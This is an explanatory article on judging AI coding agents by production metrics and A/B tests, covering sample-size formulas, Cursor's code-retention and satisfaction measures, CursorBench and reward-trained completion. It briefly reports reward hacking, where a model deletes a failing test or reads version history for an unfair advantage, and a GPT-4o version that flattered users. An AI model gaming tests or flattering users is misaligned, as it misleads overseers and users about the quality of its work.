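# Evaluating AI agents by their use and results in production

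## Production metrics and how an A/B test compares two agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools to do things such as edit files, run commands or look up a customer's order. To fix a bug, a coding agent may read a dozen files, change two of them, run the tests and edit again if one fails before returning its work. The software around the model is called a harness. It supplies the model's prompt, tools and context (the text available to the model) and executes its tool calls. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that the AI company Anthropic makes for its Claude models. Users always use the model and harness together, so a company can make an agent better or worse by changing either one.

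Companies check the effect of changes to an agent with offline evaluations and production metrics. An offline evaluation tests the agent on a fixed set of tasks, without real users. Production metrics are measured while people use the agent for real work. Examples include how often users undo the agent's changes, how long they wait, and whether they come back the next week. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the agent and compares a production metric between the groups.

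### Why a score on fixed tasks is not enough

An offline evaluation lets a company try thousands of tasks overnight and repeat them exactly, without exposing customers to a bad version. The best-known example for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. An automated grader runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. The fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has become worse (a regression).

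METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether project maintainers would want code that passes this benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes how four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposed code change, submitted for review before it joins the main code.) The maintainers did not know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expressed every result as a share of that human baseline. On this scale, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written, some broke other code, and some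 did not solve the problem.

The size of that gap depends on the models tested and how they were tested. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would have revised the work after the first comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

Graders can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers published in January 2026, describes similar problems with the company's model Opus 4.5. The model "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. It also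 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific results, until a researcher found faults in the tasks and the grading. Its score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

Even a benchmark with a perfect grader would leave out how real users work with an agent: they give vague instructions, change their minds halfway and use it in codebases that no benchmark contains. A company can also learn only from its users whether they trusted the result enough to keep it.

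### What companies measure after release

Production metrics for agents fall roughly into three groups, which measure whether the work is correct, what the agent is like to use, and how much work gets done.

| Group | Examples | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Broken tests, failed builds, reverted changes, repairs after merging | Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for |
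| Usability | Latency (waiting time), failed tool calls, corrections by the user | A fast wrong answer looks good on latency |
| Productivity | Time per task, finished tasks, merged pull requests | Easier or less useful tasks raise the count |

The quickest signal of correctness comes from continuous integration (CI), the automatic build and tests that run on each code change. Slower signals come from what people do with the code afterwards. Some revert it, and others keep it for a while and then rewrite it. The coding-tool company Cursor therefore tracks code retention, the share of agent-written code still in the codebase after a fixed time, which it calls Keep Rate.

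Reverting takes the user time and work, so it is a fairly reliable sign of failure, but whether users revert is a poor measure of success. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes the experience of Rork, a company whose agent generates thousands of mobile apps a day. Some of its users accepted mediocre apps and never reverted, while others reverted over small cosmetic flaws. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were no more reliable, because people whose app crashed pressed the button and people whose app worked mostly did not.

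Rork then had a language model rate every user message from −10 ("nothing works anymore") to +10 (preparing to publish the app). Kryzhanouski reports a 67% correlation between these ratings and whether users were still there after 30 days, compared with 34% for satisfaction surveys. The rating is therefore a useful warning that users may leave. But a change to the agent that raises the rating won't necessarily keep more users, since people with a serious project may both write more hopeful messages and stay longer.

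Many coding tools report an acceptance rate as a measure of usability. This is the share of an AI's suggestions or edits that the user accepts. The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a stricter measure, the share accepted at the first attempt, along with the number of rounds per task and the burden on reviewers. Its *Measuring collaboration quality with coding agents* (2026) warns teams against looking only at speed and volume, such as lines of code generated.

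Productivity is the hardest of the three to measure. Software companies track the merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted into the main code. Customer service departments track the resolution rate, the share of customer conversations counted as solved without a human. Neither measures the value of the finished work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. These are self-reports, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But a plausible reason for the difference is that when tasks take less time, people do more of them, including some that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher may have an agent spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have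 taken a week by hand, even though the project hardly needed it.

### The layers of an evaluation

Anthropic recommends combining several methods, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, so that one may catch a fault that another misses. Developers run offline evaluations on every change before release. Production monitoring tracks errors and usage in the live product, and A/B tests measure how a change affects users. User feedback, such as bug reports, reveals problems that nobody anticipated, and reading transcripts (the complete records of what an agent did in a session) helps explain them. Anthropic also recommends occasional studies in which trained raters grade the agent's work, mainly to check the automatic graders.

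Suppose an update makes a coding agent run the whole test suite after every small edit. The offline score goes up because the agent now catches more of its own mistakes. Monitoring shows that waiting times have doubled for customers with large codebases. An A/B test can show whether the update makes those customers give up on more tasks, but not why. A few of them may complain that the agent "hangs". Someone who reads ten transcripts will see the cause within minutes.

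The methods also differ in whom a mistake affects. Monitoring and feedback reveal a problem only after it has reached users. An A/B test exposes some users to a version that may be worse, for days or weeks, but it is the only method in the list that separates the effect of the change from everything else that happened in the same period.

### An A/B test step by step

Websites have relied on A/B tests for about two decades. Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025). One reason is that experts are bad at predicting which changes will help. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), which draws on work on the company's search engine, Bing.

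Suppose a company has changed its coding agent's harness and wants to know whether the agent now finishes more tasks. The old version is A and the new one is B.

The company first chooses the unit of randomisation, which is what it randomly assigns to A or B. If it assigned each session separately, the same developer could get both versions, and a bad experience with one would affect how they used the other. Companies therefore usually assign each user to one version for the whole test. For coding agents, assigning individual users may still not keep the versions separate, because colleagues share a codebase and a fault that B introduces can break tests that A later has to pass. Medical trials have the same problem, called contamination. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) describes the usual solution, which is to assign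 whole groups of people. A software company can do this by assigning whole teams.

Each new A/B test also needs a fresh random assignment of users. In one Bing experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and Kohavi and colleagues (2012) found that those users' behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. Anyone who reused the same groups for the next test would have blamed the change being tested for the bug's after-effects.

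The company names its main metric before the test starts. If it instead checked twenty metrics afterwards, using the usual 5% threshold, on average one would show a statistically significant change by chance even if the two agents performed equally well. Here the main metric might be the share of sessions that end in a finished task. A task counts as finished if the code passes CI and the user does not revert it within a day.

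Guardrail metrics must not get worse, whatever happens to the main metric. Waiting time, cost per task and the share of users who return are obvious candidates. Another guardrail protects the experiment itself by checking that the sizes of the two groups match the plan. Kohavi and colleagues (2025) discuss a study of online advertisements that planned an even split but recorded 65,495 showings of one version and 83,331 of the other, a gap that chance would almost never produce. In a test of agents, this could happen if version B sometimes crashed on startup and the crashed sessions never reached the log, which would leave B's worst failures out of its results.

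The company also fixes the test's duration in advance. A week is the minimum, because people work differently at weekends and some effects take time to fade. For example, users may try a new feature a few times out of curiosity and then forget it. A common mistake is to check the results early and stop the test when they look good. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) give an example from an A/A test, in which both groups receive the same version as a check on the testing system. The first four days showed a steady upward trend, and a feature owner who thought one group had a new version would have expected it to overtake the old one by the sixth day. Miller's remedy, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, is to commit to a sample size beforehand.

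At the end of the test, the company computes the difference between the groups and a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If each group had 25,600 sessions, and A finished the task in 80% of them and B in 81%, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, assuming the sessions are independent. The whole interval is above zero, so the company releases B if the guardrails held. If the interval had included zero, the test would not have established which version is better, and the two could still differ.

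### How many sessions a test needs

The number 25,600 comes from a rule of thumb. For a metric that is a success rate, each group needs about

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

sessions, where p is the expected success rate and δ is the smallest difference that the company wants to be able to detect. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The 16 contains two conventions: the test should raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases where the versions do not differ, and it should detect a true difference of size δ in 80% of cases. These conventions correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which practitioners round up.

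With p = 0.8, the numerator is 16 × 0.16 = 2.56. Dividing by 0.01² gives 25,600 sessions per group to detect a difference of one percentage point. For a difference of 0.3 points, the same calculation gives about 284,000 sessions per group, about 11 times as many, because δ is squared.

Changes to mature products mostly produce differences this small. At Bing, a change rarely had an effect of more than 0.3%. Kohavi and colleagues (2025) also cite Airbnb, where 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. Switching an agent to a new model may well have a larger effect on its success rate, but rewording its prompt often will not.

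A test that is too small can miss real improvements, and it exaggerates the ones it detects. With 1,024 sessions per group and the same 80% success rate, an observed difference must be about 3.5 points or more to count as significant. If B is truly one point better, any significant gain measured for B is therefore at least about 3.5 times the true gain. Such exaggeration probably explains the result of a 2023 paper, which reported from 919 website visits that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test three times, each with over two thousand times as many users, and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which was statistically significant.

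The rule also assumes that each session is a separate piece of evidence, which is false for most agents. One developer may run twenty sessions on the same codebase with the same habits. If the agent copes badly with that codebase, it will cope badly twenty times. Rutterford and colleagues give the correction for trials that assign people in groups, and it applies equally to sessions that belong to one user. The company multiplies the required number by

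1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ measures how alike one user's sessions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). With 20 sessions per user and ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

| Difference to detect (from 80%) | Sessions per group if independent | With 20 sessions per user, ρ = 0.1 | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,024 | about 3,000 | about 150 |
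| 1 point | 25,600 | about 74,000 | about 3,700 |
| 0.3 points | about 284,000 | about 825,000 | about 41,000 |

Correcting for repeated sessions by the same users can reverse a decision. In the example above, where B finished 81% of tasks and A 80%, the correction widens the confidence interval for the difference from 0.3–1.7 points to between −0.2 and 2.2. The interval now includes zero, so the result no longer supports releasing B.

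A company has to estimate ρ for coding agents from its own logs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but for groups such as seminar classes. The formula also assumes that m is the same for everyone, so using the average when a few users run hundreds of sessions makes the result too low. Researchers at Apple encountered the problem in ordinary product tests. In *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a small example where the usual formula gives 1,440 sessions per group and the corrected one gives 3,986. They also mention a real experiment that was planned for one week but needed four.

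User traffic is thus scarce even at very large companies, so teams may use offline scores to choose which versions to test. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, checked how well this works for a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours, applied it to candidate versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts, and later compared its predictions with A/B test results. In 31 of 113 comparisons, the raw score predicted a gain in user engagement where the test showed a loss, or the reverse.

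A corrected score, which also used three facts known before the test, made no such errors. Most of the improvement came from knowing whether the candidate model belonged to a stronger or weaker class than the one it would replace. All 31 errors had occurred in comparisons between models of different classes. Between models of the same class, the corrected score was not clearly better than the raw one. Li and colleagues use the corrected score to choose what to test and the A/B test to decide what to release.

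### When a metric points the wrong way

Like nearly every production metric, the engagement that Meta measured is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. A company that wants to know whether its agent is useful counts merged pull requests or returning users because it can't measure usefulness directly from its logs.

Proxies often mislead because the measured cases differ from those left out, which is called a selection effect. For example, users who press the thumbs-down button are not typical users. Comparing self-selected groups leads to the same kind of error. Slides by Kohavi (2016) report that users who see more error messages are less likely to abandon a product. Heavy users see more errors because they use the product more, and they are also more likely to stay. Showing users more errors would not improve retention. Similarly, a company that finds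 higher retention among customers who switched on its new agent should expect much of the difference to arise because heavy users are more likely to switch it on.

Random assignment removes this distortion because it spreads heavy users evenly across both groups. It doesn't fix a badly chosen proxy, as Bing learned when a bug in an experiment gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives at the time had long-term goals that included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version did better on the metrics closest to those goals.

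Kohavi and colleagues (2012) explain that people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and that they clicked on advertisements because these looked more relevant next to bad results. Over a longer time they would have moved to another search engine, but an experiment of a few weeks is too short to show that.

To find a better metric they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

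queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the test's design sets it. Queries per session should fall when search improves, provided that people still find their answer and have not just given up. Sessions per user ought to rise if satisfied people come back more often, so Bing made it a key part of its main metric. Bing also kept revenue in the metric, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook, that Bing weighs it against measures of user experience, because a page full of advertisements would score best on revenue alone.

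Metrics for agents have the same ambiguity. A user who sends an agent fifteen messages in an hour may be building something ambitious or repeatedly asking it to fix the same problem.

The misleading result at Bing came from a bug, and nobody was trying to raise the number of queries. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or models optimise for it. A team with a target for queries per user would sooner or later have found changes that raised the number as the bug had. In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, after an A/B test had favoured it.

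The corresponding problem in training AI models is reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward by deleting a failing test. Offline evaluations have similar weaknesses. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the project's version history, which contained traces of earlier attempts at the same task.

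Sessions per user is harder to inflate with a bad product, but small changes in it are hard to detect. For most metrics, a longer test narrows the confidence interval. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) found that the interval for sessions per user hardly narrowed over a month, because the differences between users grew about as fast as the data accumulated. The only way to detect a smaller effect was to put more users into the test each day.

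## Cursor's A/B tests of code retention and user satisfaction

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Users can run the agent on models from several AI companies or on Cursor's own model, Composer. Cursor builds the agent's harness and adapts it to each model. Many of its tests are therefore about harness choices, such as which tools the agent gets or what happens when its context fills up.

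*Continually improving our agent harness*, a spring 2026 company blog post by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor runs two or more versions of its agent harness side by side on real usage. Some metrics, such as waiting time, the number of tool calls and the amount of text the model processes, come straight from the logs. To judge the agent's work, Cursor measures how much of the agent's code stays in the codebase and looks at what the user writes next.

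### Code retention

To calculate Keep Rate, Cursor takes a set of changes that the agent proposed and checks after fixed intervals how much of it remains. For example, if an agent writes 100 lines and the user deletes 10 immediately, then has the agent rewrite another 20 an hour later, Keep Rate counted by line is 70%. The deletion and the rewrite both lower the score because the agent's first answer was not what the user needed.

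Cursor has not published the intervals at which it measures code retention in its A/B tests, or whether it counts lines, edits or files. Its public usage statistics count accepted AI-written lines that are still present after 60 minutes, so they exclude lines that the user rejected at the outset.

The measured retention rate depends on which code is counted. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. Of all the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit (a saved set of changes in the project's history). Excluding code that the agents themselves overwrote before the commit, the figure is 65.4%. Most of the lost code was code that users decided not to commit.

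People may delete code for reasons unrelated to its quality. The user may have asked for two designs to compare, or dropped the feature after a meeting. A colleague may have moved a function to another file, which a system that tracks code by location would count as a deletion. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an analysis of about 649,000 lines from merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors than the code itself of whether agent-written lines would be modified. Code in frequently edited files tends to be rewritten, whoever wrote it. In an A/B test, frequently edited files and changed plans affect both groups about equally, so they make the result noisier without favouring either version.

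Users may also keep code because they haven't read it. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, often called vibe coding, with sessions in which the user and the agent both contributed. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 55.9% when they wrote some themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vibe-coded commits were also the least secure. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in them, compared with 0.15 in the jointly written commits and 0.12 where humans wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that careless reading let the vulnerabilities through.

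Developers check less and less of the code they write with Cursor. Using Cursor's own data, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. Unchecked code mostly stays in place whichever version of the agent wrote it, so a rise in Keep Rate that month would not necessarily have meant that the agent had improved. An A/B test handles this better because both groups contain about the same share of developers who don't check, but their code still makes a real difference between the versions look smaller.

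The test would fail if one version caused people to read less of the code. An agent that ended every task with a confident summary might persuade more users to skip the review, which would raise its Keep Rate even if its code were no better. Training carries a similar risk because Cursor has also trained Composer on kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev.

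The length of the window also matters. A 60-minute window gives a quick result but misses faults that a reviewer finds the next morning or a customer finds three weeks later. A window of several months would catch more of these faults but would also count many more deletions that have nothing to do with the agent.

Studies with longer windows also show how much the conclusion can depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed code in the same 215 projects for at least five months and varied nine choices, including the unit of counting and the definition of a modification. They ran 22 analyses across projects for Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for one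 commit often changing many lines in the same project, only 3 did, which was no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

Cursor's A/B tests compare two versions of an agent. Cursor still has to make most of the same choices as a study of whether agents write more durable code than humans, including how much weight to give large edits. If it measures retention by line, one generated file of 3,000 lines outweighs a hundred small bug fixes.

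### What the user writes next

For the second measure, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. According to Heule and Katz, moving on to the next feature is a strong sign that the agent did its job, while pasting in a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) is a reliable sign that it didn't. Like the message ratings that Rork uses, this measure has the advantage of requiring nothing extra from the user.

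Google's *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed such messages in about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 of the company's developers and a coding assistant. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of the turns. A language model rated the tone of their messages as positive or negative in about 8% of the turns, nearly all of them negative. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, its ratings matched theirs in 75% of cases.

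Tone alone therefore gives no information about most messages. Cursor can learn more from the same text by looking at what the user is trying to do. "Now add a logout button" has a neutral tone, but it suggests that the login page works. The user may not have tried the login page yet, though, or may have fixed it by hand.

Stack traces are also ambiguous. Google's model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so Nam and colleagues added a step that removed them and rated only what the developer had written. Cursor counts a pasted stack trace as a failure. Both approaches can be right, since a calm developer may be reporting that the agent's code crashed. But the trace may also come from an old bug that the developer wants fixed next, and the model can't distinguish these cases without the earlier conversation.

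Even a perfect reading of the user's message would only give the user's opinion. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be happy with code that looks plausible but is subtly wrong. Corrections are also a normal part of the work. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. A dissatisfaction rate therefore means little by itself, but it is useful when a company compares two randomly assigned groups.

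The signal seems to be weaker outside programming. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction in English conversations where users had labelled 17.8% of their own messages as dissatisfied. Random guessing would score 17.8% on their measure of precision, and their models scored up to 15 percentage points more. Dissatisfaction is probably easier to detect in coding because broken code produces error messages.

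One way to deal with a fallible model is to correct it with a small number of real ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in A/B tests with 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Only about 5% of the sessions had a star rating from the user. The researchers trained a model to predict the rating from features of the session, such as the user's mood and whether the agent had pushed code to the repository. For each version of the agent they then calculated

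estimated satisfaction = R + λ(U − L)

where R is the mean of the real ratings, U is the mean predicted rating in sessions without a real one, and L is the mean predicted rating in sessions that have one. If the model is half a star too generous everywhere, the error appears in both U and L and cancels out. The factor λ sets how much the predictions count, and is small when they are poor.

This made the confidence intervals almost 40% narrower than those from the real ratings alone. The method works only if rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike, but in OpenHands, users sent noticeably more messages in the rated sessions. Cursor has not published how often its own model's judgements agree with users' ratings.

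### The semantic search experiment

Cursor published its most informative A/B test in November 2025, in *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain). The test evaluated semantic search, a tool that lets the agent find code by its meaning. Coding agents usually search with grep, a program that finds exact patterns of text. In semantic search, an embedding model turns each piece of code and the agent's question into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. A search for "where do we handle authentication?" can then find a function called `verifySession` even if the word "authentication" appears nowhere in it.

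Both groups in the test used the same model. One group's agent had semantic search as well as grep, and the other's had only grep and similar tools.

| Measure | Result | Baseline group |
|---|---|---|
| Code retention, all codebases | 0.3% higher with semantic search | Without the tool |
| Code retention, codebases of 1,000 files or more | 2.6% higher with semantic search | Without the tool |
| Dissatisfied follow-up requests | 2.2% more without semantic search | With the tool |

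The baseline in the last row changes to users with the tool. For every 1,000 dissatisfied requests they sent, an equal number of users without it sent 1,022. Adding the tool therefore removed 22 of 1,022 such requests, or 2.15%. Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, warns against treating the 2.2% increase and the 2.15% reduction as the same, although the difference is tiny here. Cursor's post doesn't specify whether the increase is in per cent or percentage points, which matters more. If 10% of requests were dissatisfied when users had the tool, removing it would raise the share to 10.2% if the increase is 2.2 per cent, or to 12.2% if it is 2.2 percentage points.

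These effects look small next to the offline result. On Cursor's own set of questions about codebases, semantic search made the agent's answers 12.5% more accurate on average, and between 6.5% and 23.5% depending on the model. Heule and colleagues explain that the A/B test covered all requests to the agent, and many of those don't require any search. If the tool makes no difference to the other requests, then roughly

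average effect = share of requests affected × effect on those requests

A small average gain can come from a large gain on a few requests. If one request in twenty benefits and retention rises by 6% on those, the average rises by 0.3%. Someone who saw only the average might remove a tool that some users depend on. Cursor's retention gains of 0.3% overall and 2.6% in large codebases fit this pattern. Even if semantic search did nothing in smaller codebases, large ones would need to supply only about 12% of the measured code (0.3 divided by 2.6) to produce the overall result.

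Slow indexing may have diluted the effect further. Stribling explains in *Securely indexing large codebases* that Cursor's semantic search becomes available only after the editor has done at least 80% of the indexing, which could take hours in a codebase with tens of thousands of files. Some users in the group with the tool, those with the largest codebases, may therefore have started work without it.

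A company that wants to compare a subset of sessions should split both groups by something the tool can't influence, such as the size of the codebase when the session starts. It shouldn't look only at sessions in which the agent used semantic search. The group without the tool has no such sessions, and an agent probably uses the tool more on difficult requests, so this would bring back the selection effect that random assignment had removed.

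The company should choose the cut-off, like its main metric, before it sees the results. Cursor has not said how it chose 1,000 files, and it has published no sample sizes or confidence intervals for any of the three results. Detecting a difference as small as 0.3 points takes hundreds of thousands of sessions per group. Heavy users may also dominate the average. Cursor reported in 2026 that a tenth of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

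Evidence from other companies also suggests a modest benefit that depends on the task. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search let GitHub's agent finish tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality. Rogut, who works for turbopuffer, the supplier of Cursor's search database, tested semantic search with Claude Code on 50 tasks. The share of opened files that were relevant rose from about 65% to 87%, partly because Rogut also limited how much of a file the agent could read at once. But the agent did not find more of the files it needed. Semantic search did better when related pieces of code used different names, and grep did better when the agent could follow a known name from file to file.

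### The summarisation model that Cursor shelved

A long session can outgrow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. A poor summary can lose a decision that the user made an hour earlier. Heule and Katz report that Cursor ran an A/B test of a more expensive model for writing these summaries. The model made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, and the company shelved the idea because of the cost.

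Whether that was the right decision depends on how precise the test was. Suppose Cursor would have paid for the better model if it raised Keep Rate by one percentage point. A confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.3 points would rule out such a gain, but one from −1.5 to 1.8 points would not. Cursor has not published the interval.

The result may also be diluted, as in the semantic search test. Short sessions never need a summary, so an average over all sessions would barely change even if the better model kept many of the longest ones from failing.

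The finding is still plausible. Chen and colleagues found that changing how OpenHands manages its memory could save money without making users less satisfied. In their tests, changes to the harness shifted satisfaction by less than 3%, while a stronger model raised it by 6 to 8%.

### Monitoring tool errors

A/B tests compare versions that a company has chosen to test, so they don't detect a tool that suddenly breaks for everyone. Cursor therefore also monitors how often the agent's tool calls fail. Heule and Katz describe these error rates as indicators of a possible wider problem, since they don't directly measure whether the agent did a good job.

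A failed tool call can do harm even when the agent recovers, because the error message stays in the context, where it uses up space and can make the model's later decisions worse. Agents may take about a hundred steps on difficult tasks. If each step is one tool call that succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 99.9% reliability it is about 10%. Cursor reports that in a concentrated effort in early 2026 it brought all its tools to at least 99% reliability, and many to 99.9%.

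Cursor sorts the errors by cause:

| Class of error | Typical cause | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A bug in the harness | The rate for any tool passes a fixed threshold |
| InvalidArguments, UnexpectedEnvironment | The model makes a mistake, or its context contains contradictions | The rate rises well above its usual level |
| ProviderError | An outside service, such as web search, is down | The same |
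| Timeout, UserAborted | A slow tool or a huge codebase; the user stops the call | The same |

All of these errors except the unknown ones occur in normal use. A model sometimes tries to read a file that doesn't exist. A grep search may time out because Cursor has made the tool slower, or because the codebase is very large and the model wrote an inefficient query. A fixed threshold would either raise constant false alarms or miss real faults.

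Cursor therefore calculates a separate baseline for each combination of tool and model. Suppose one model normally gets 4% of its file edits wrong and another gets 1% wrong. If the second model's rate jumps to 3%, something has probably broken, even though that is still lower than the first model's rate. With one baseline for all models, the jump could go unnoticed. A single baseline could also cause a false alarm if many users switched from the second model to the first, because the overall error rate would rise even though neither model had changed.

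Once a week, an agent searches the logs for errors that are new or have recently become more common, and writes tickets for them. Other agents start many of the repairs.

### CursorBench and its agreement with live metrics

Before a change or a new model reaches users, Cursor tests it offline on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Jain's March 2026 post, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that Cursor finds tasks with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. This gives Cursor a real prompt from one of its engineers and a solution that somebody accepted. AI graders score other models' answers, because a vague request can have many good solutions. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training.

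Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much these tasks differ from public ones. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded. The agent gets the code and the production logs, which are full of unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which keeps the error from the first attempt in memory. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, mentions a task that consists of a stack trace and the word "fix", and another that names the wrong part of the code as the cause to test whether the model objects.

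Tasks collected this way all come from requests that led to committed code, so requests on which the agent failed completely are probably rare in the benchmark. The engineers also all work for a company that builds coding agents, and they may write different prompts from its customers.

Scores are comparable only within one version of Cursor's benchmark. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3, and its successor, Composer 2.5, scored 27.7% on the harder version 4.0. On version 4.1, current in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4% at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reaches 61.3% at its highest setting, at $48.11 per task. Cursor warns that small differences between scores may not be statistically meaningful.

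Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches Cursor's live metrics more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. For this comparison, Cursor combines several measures of the agent's output and users' behaviour and looks for consistent movement across them, so that no single proxy determines the result. The published evidence is a chart without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and Cursor has not disclosed which measures it combines or how it weights them.

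How users came to use each model also matters. If they chose the models themselves, many may have kept the most expensive one for their hardest problems, and its code would then need more corrections than code from a cheap model used for simple edits. Assigning models at random would prevent this. Jain describes controlled experiments for features such as semantic search, but doesn't say whether Cursor compared the models in the same way.

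Outsiders can't check the ranking, because the tasks are private. The research group Epoch AI lists CursorBench results but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it has ranked its own Composer models against those of its suppliers.

Cursor built its own benchmark because public benchmark results can differ from users' preferences. The OpenHands study provides independent evidence of this. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but when Chen and colleagues divided the users' work into seven kinds of task, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of them.

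## Training on user reactions in Copilot, Cursor Tab and Composer

Cursor uses code retention and dissatisfied replies in A/B tests to choose between versions that its engineers have built. A company can also train a model directly on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries different actions, each action gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes actions with a high reward more likely.

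Training on user reactions is much more likely than an A/B test to exploit flaws in the metric. Usually nobody built either version in an A/B test to exploit the metric, whereas training makes a long series of small changes in whatever direction raises the reward, including changes that do nothing for the user. GitHub and Cursor have both described this happening to them. Their experience began with code completion, which is simpler than an agent's work because the model makes one suggestion and the user either accepts it or doesn't.

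### Acceptance rate in GitHub Copilot

The original GitHub Copilot predicted what a programmer would type next and showed it as grey text, which the programmer could accept by pressing Tab. In early 2022 GitHub looked for usage data that reflected whether the suggestions helped. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues sent a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents rated twelve statements about their productivity from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating with several metrics. These included the acceptance rate, which was 27%, and persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after intervals ranging from 30 seconds to ten minutes.

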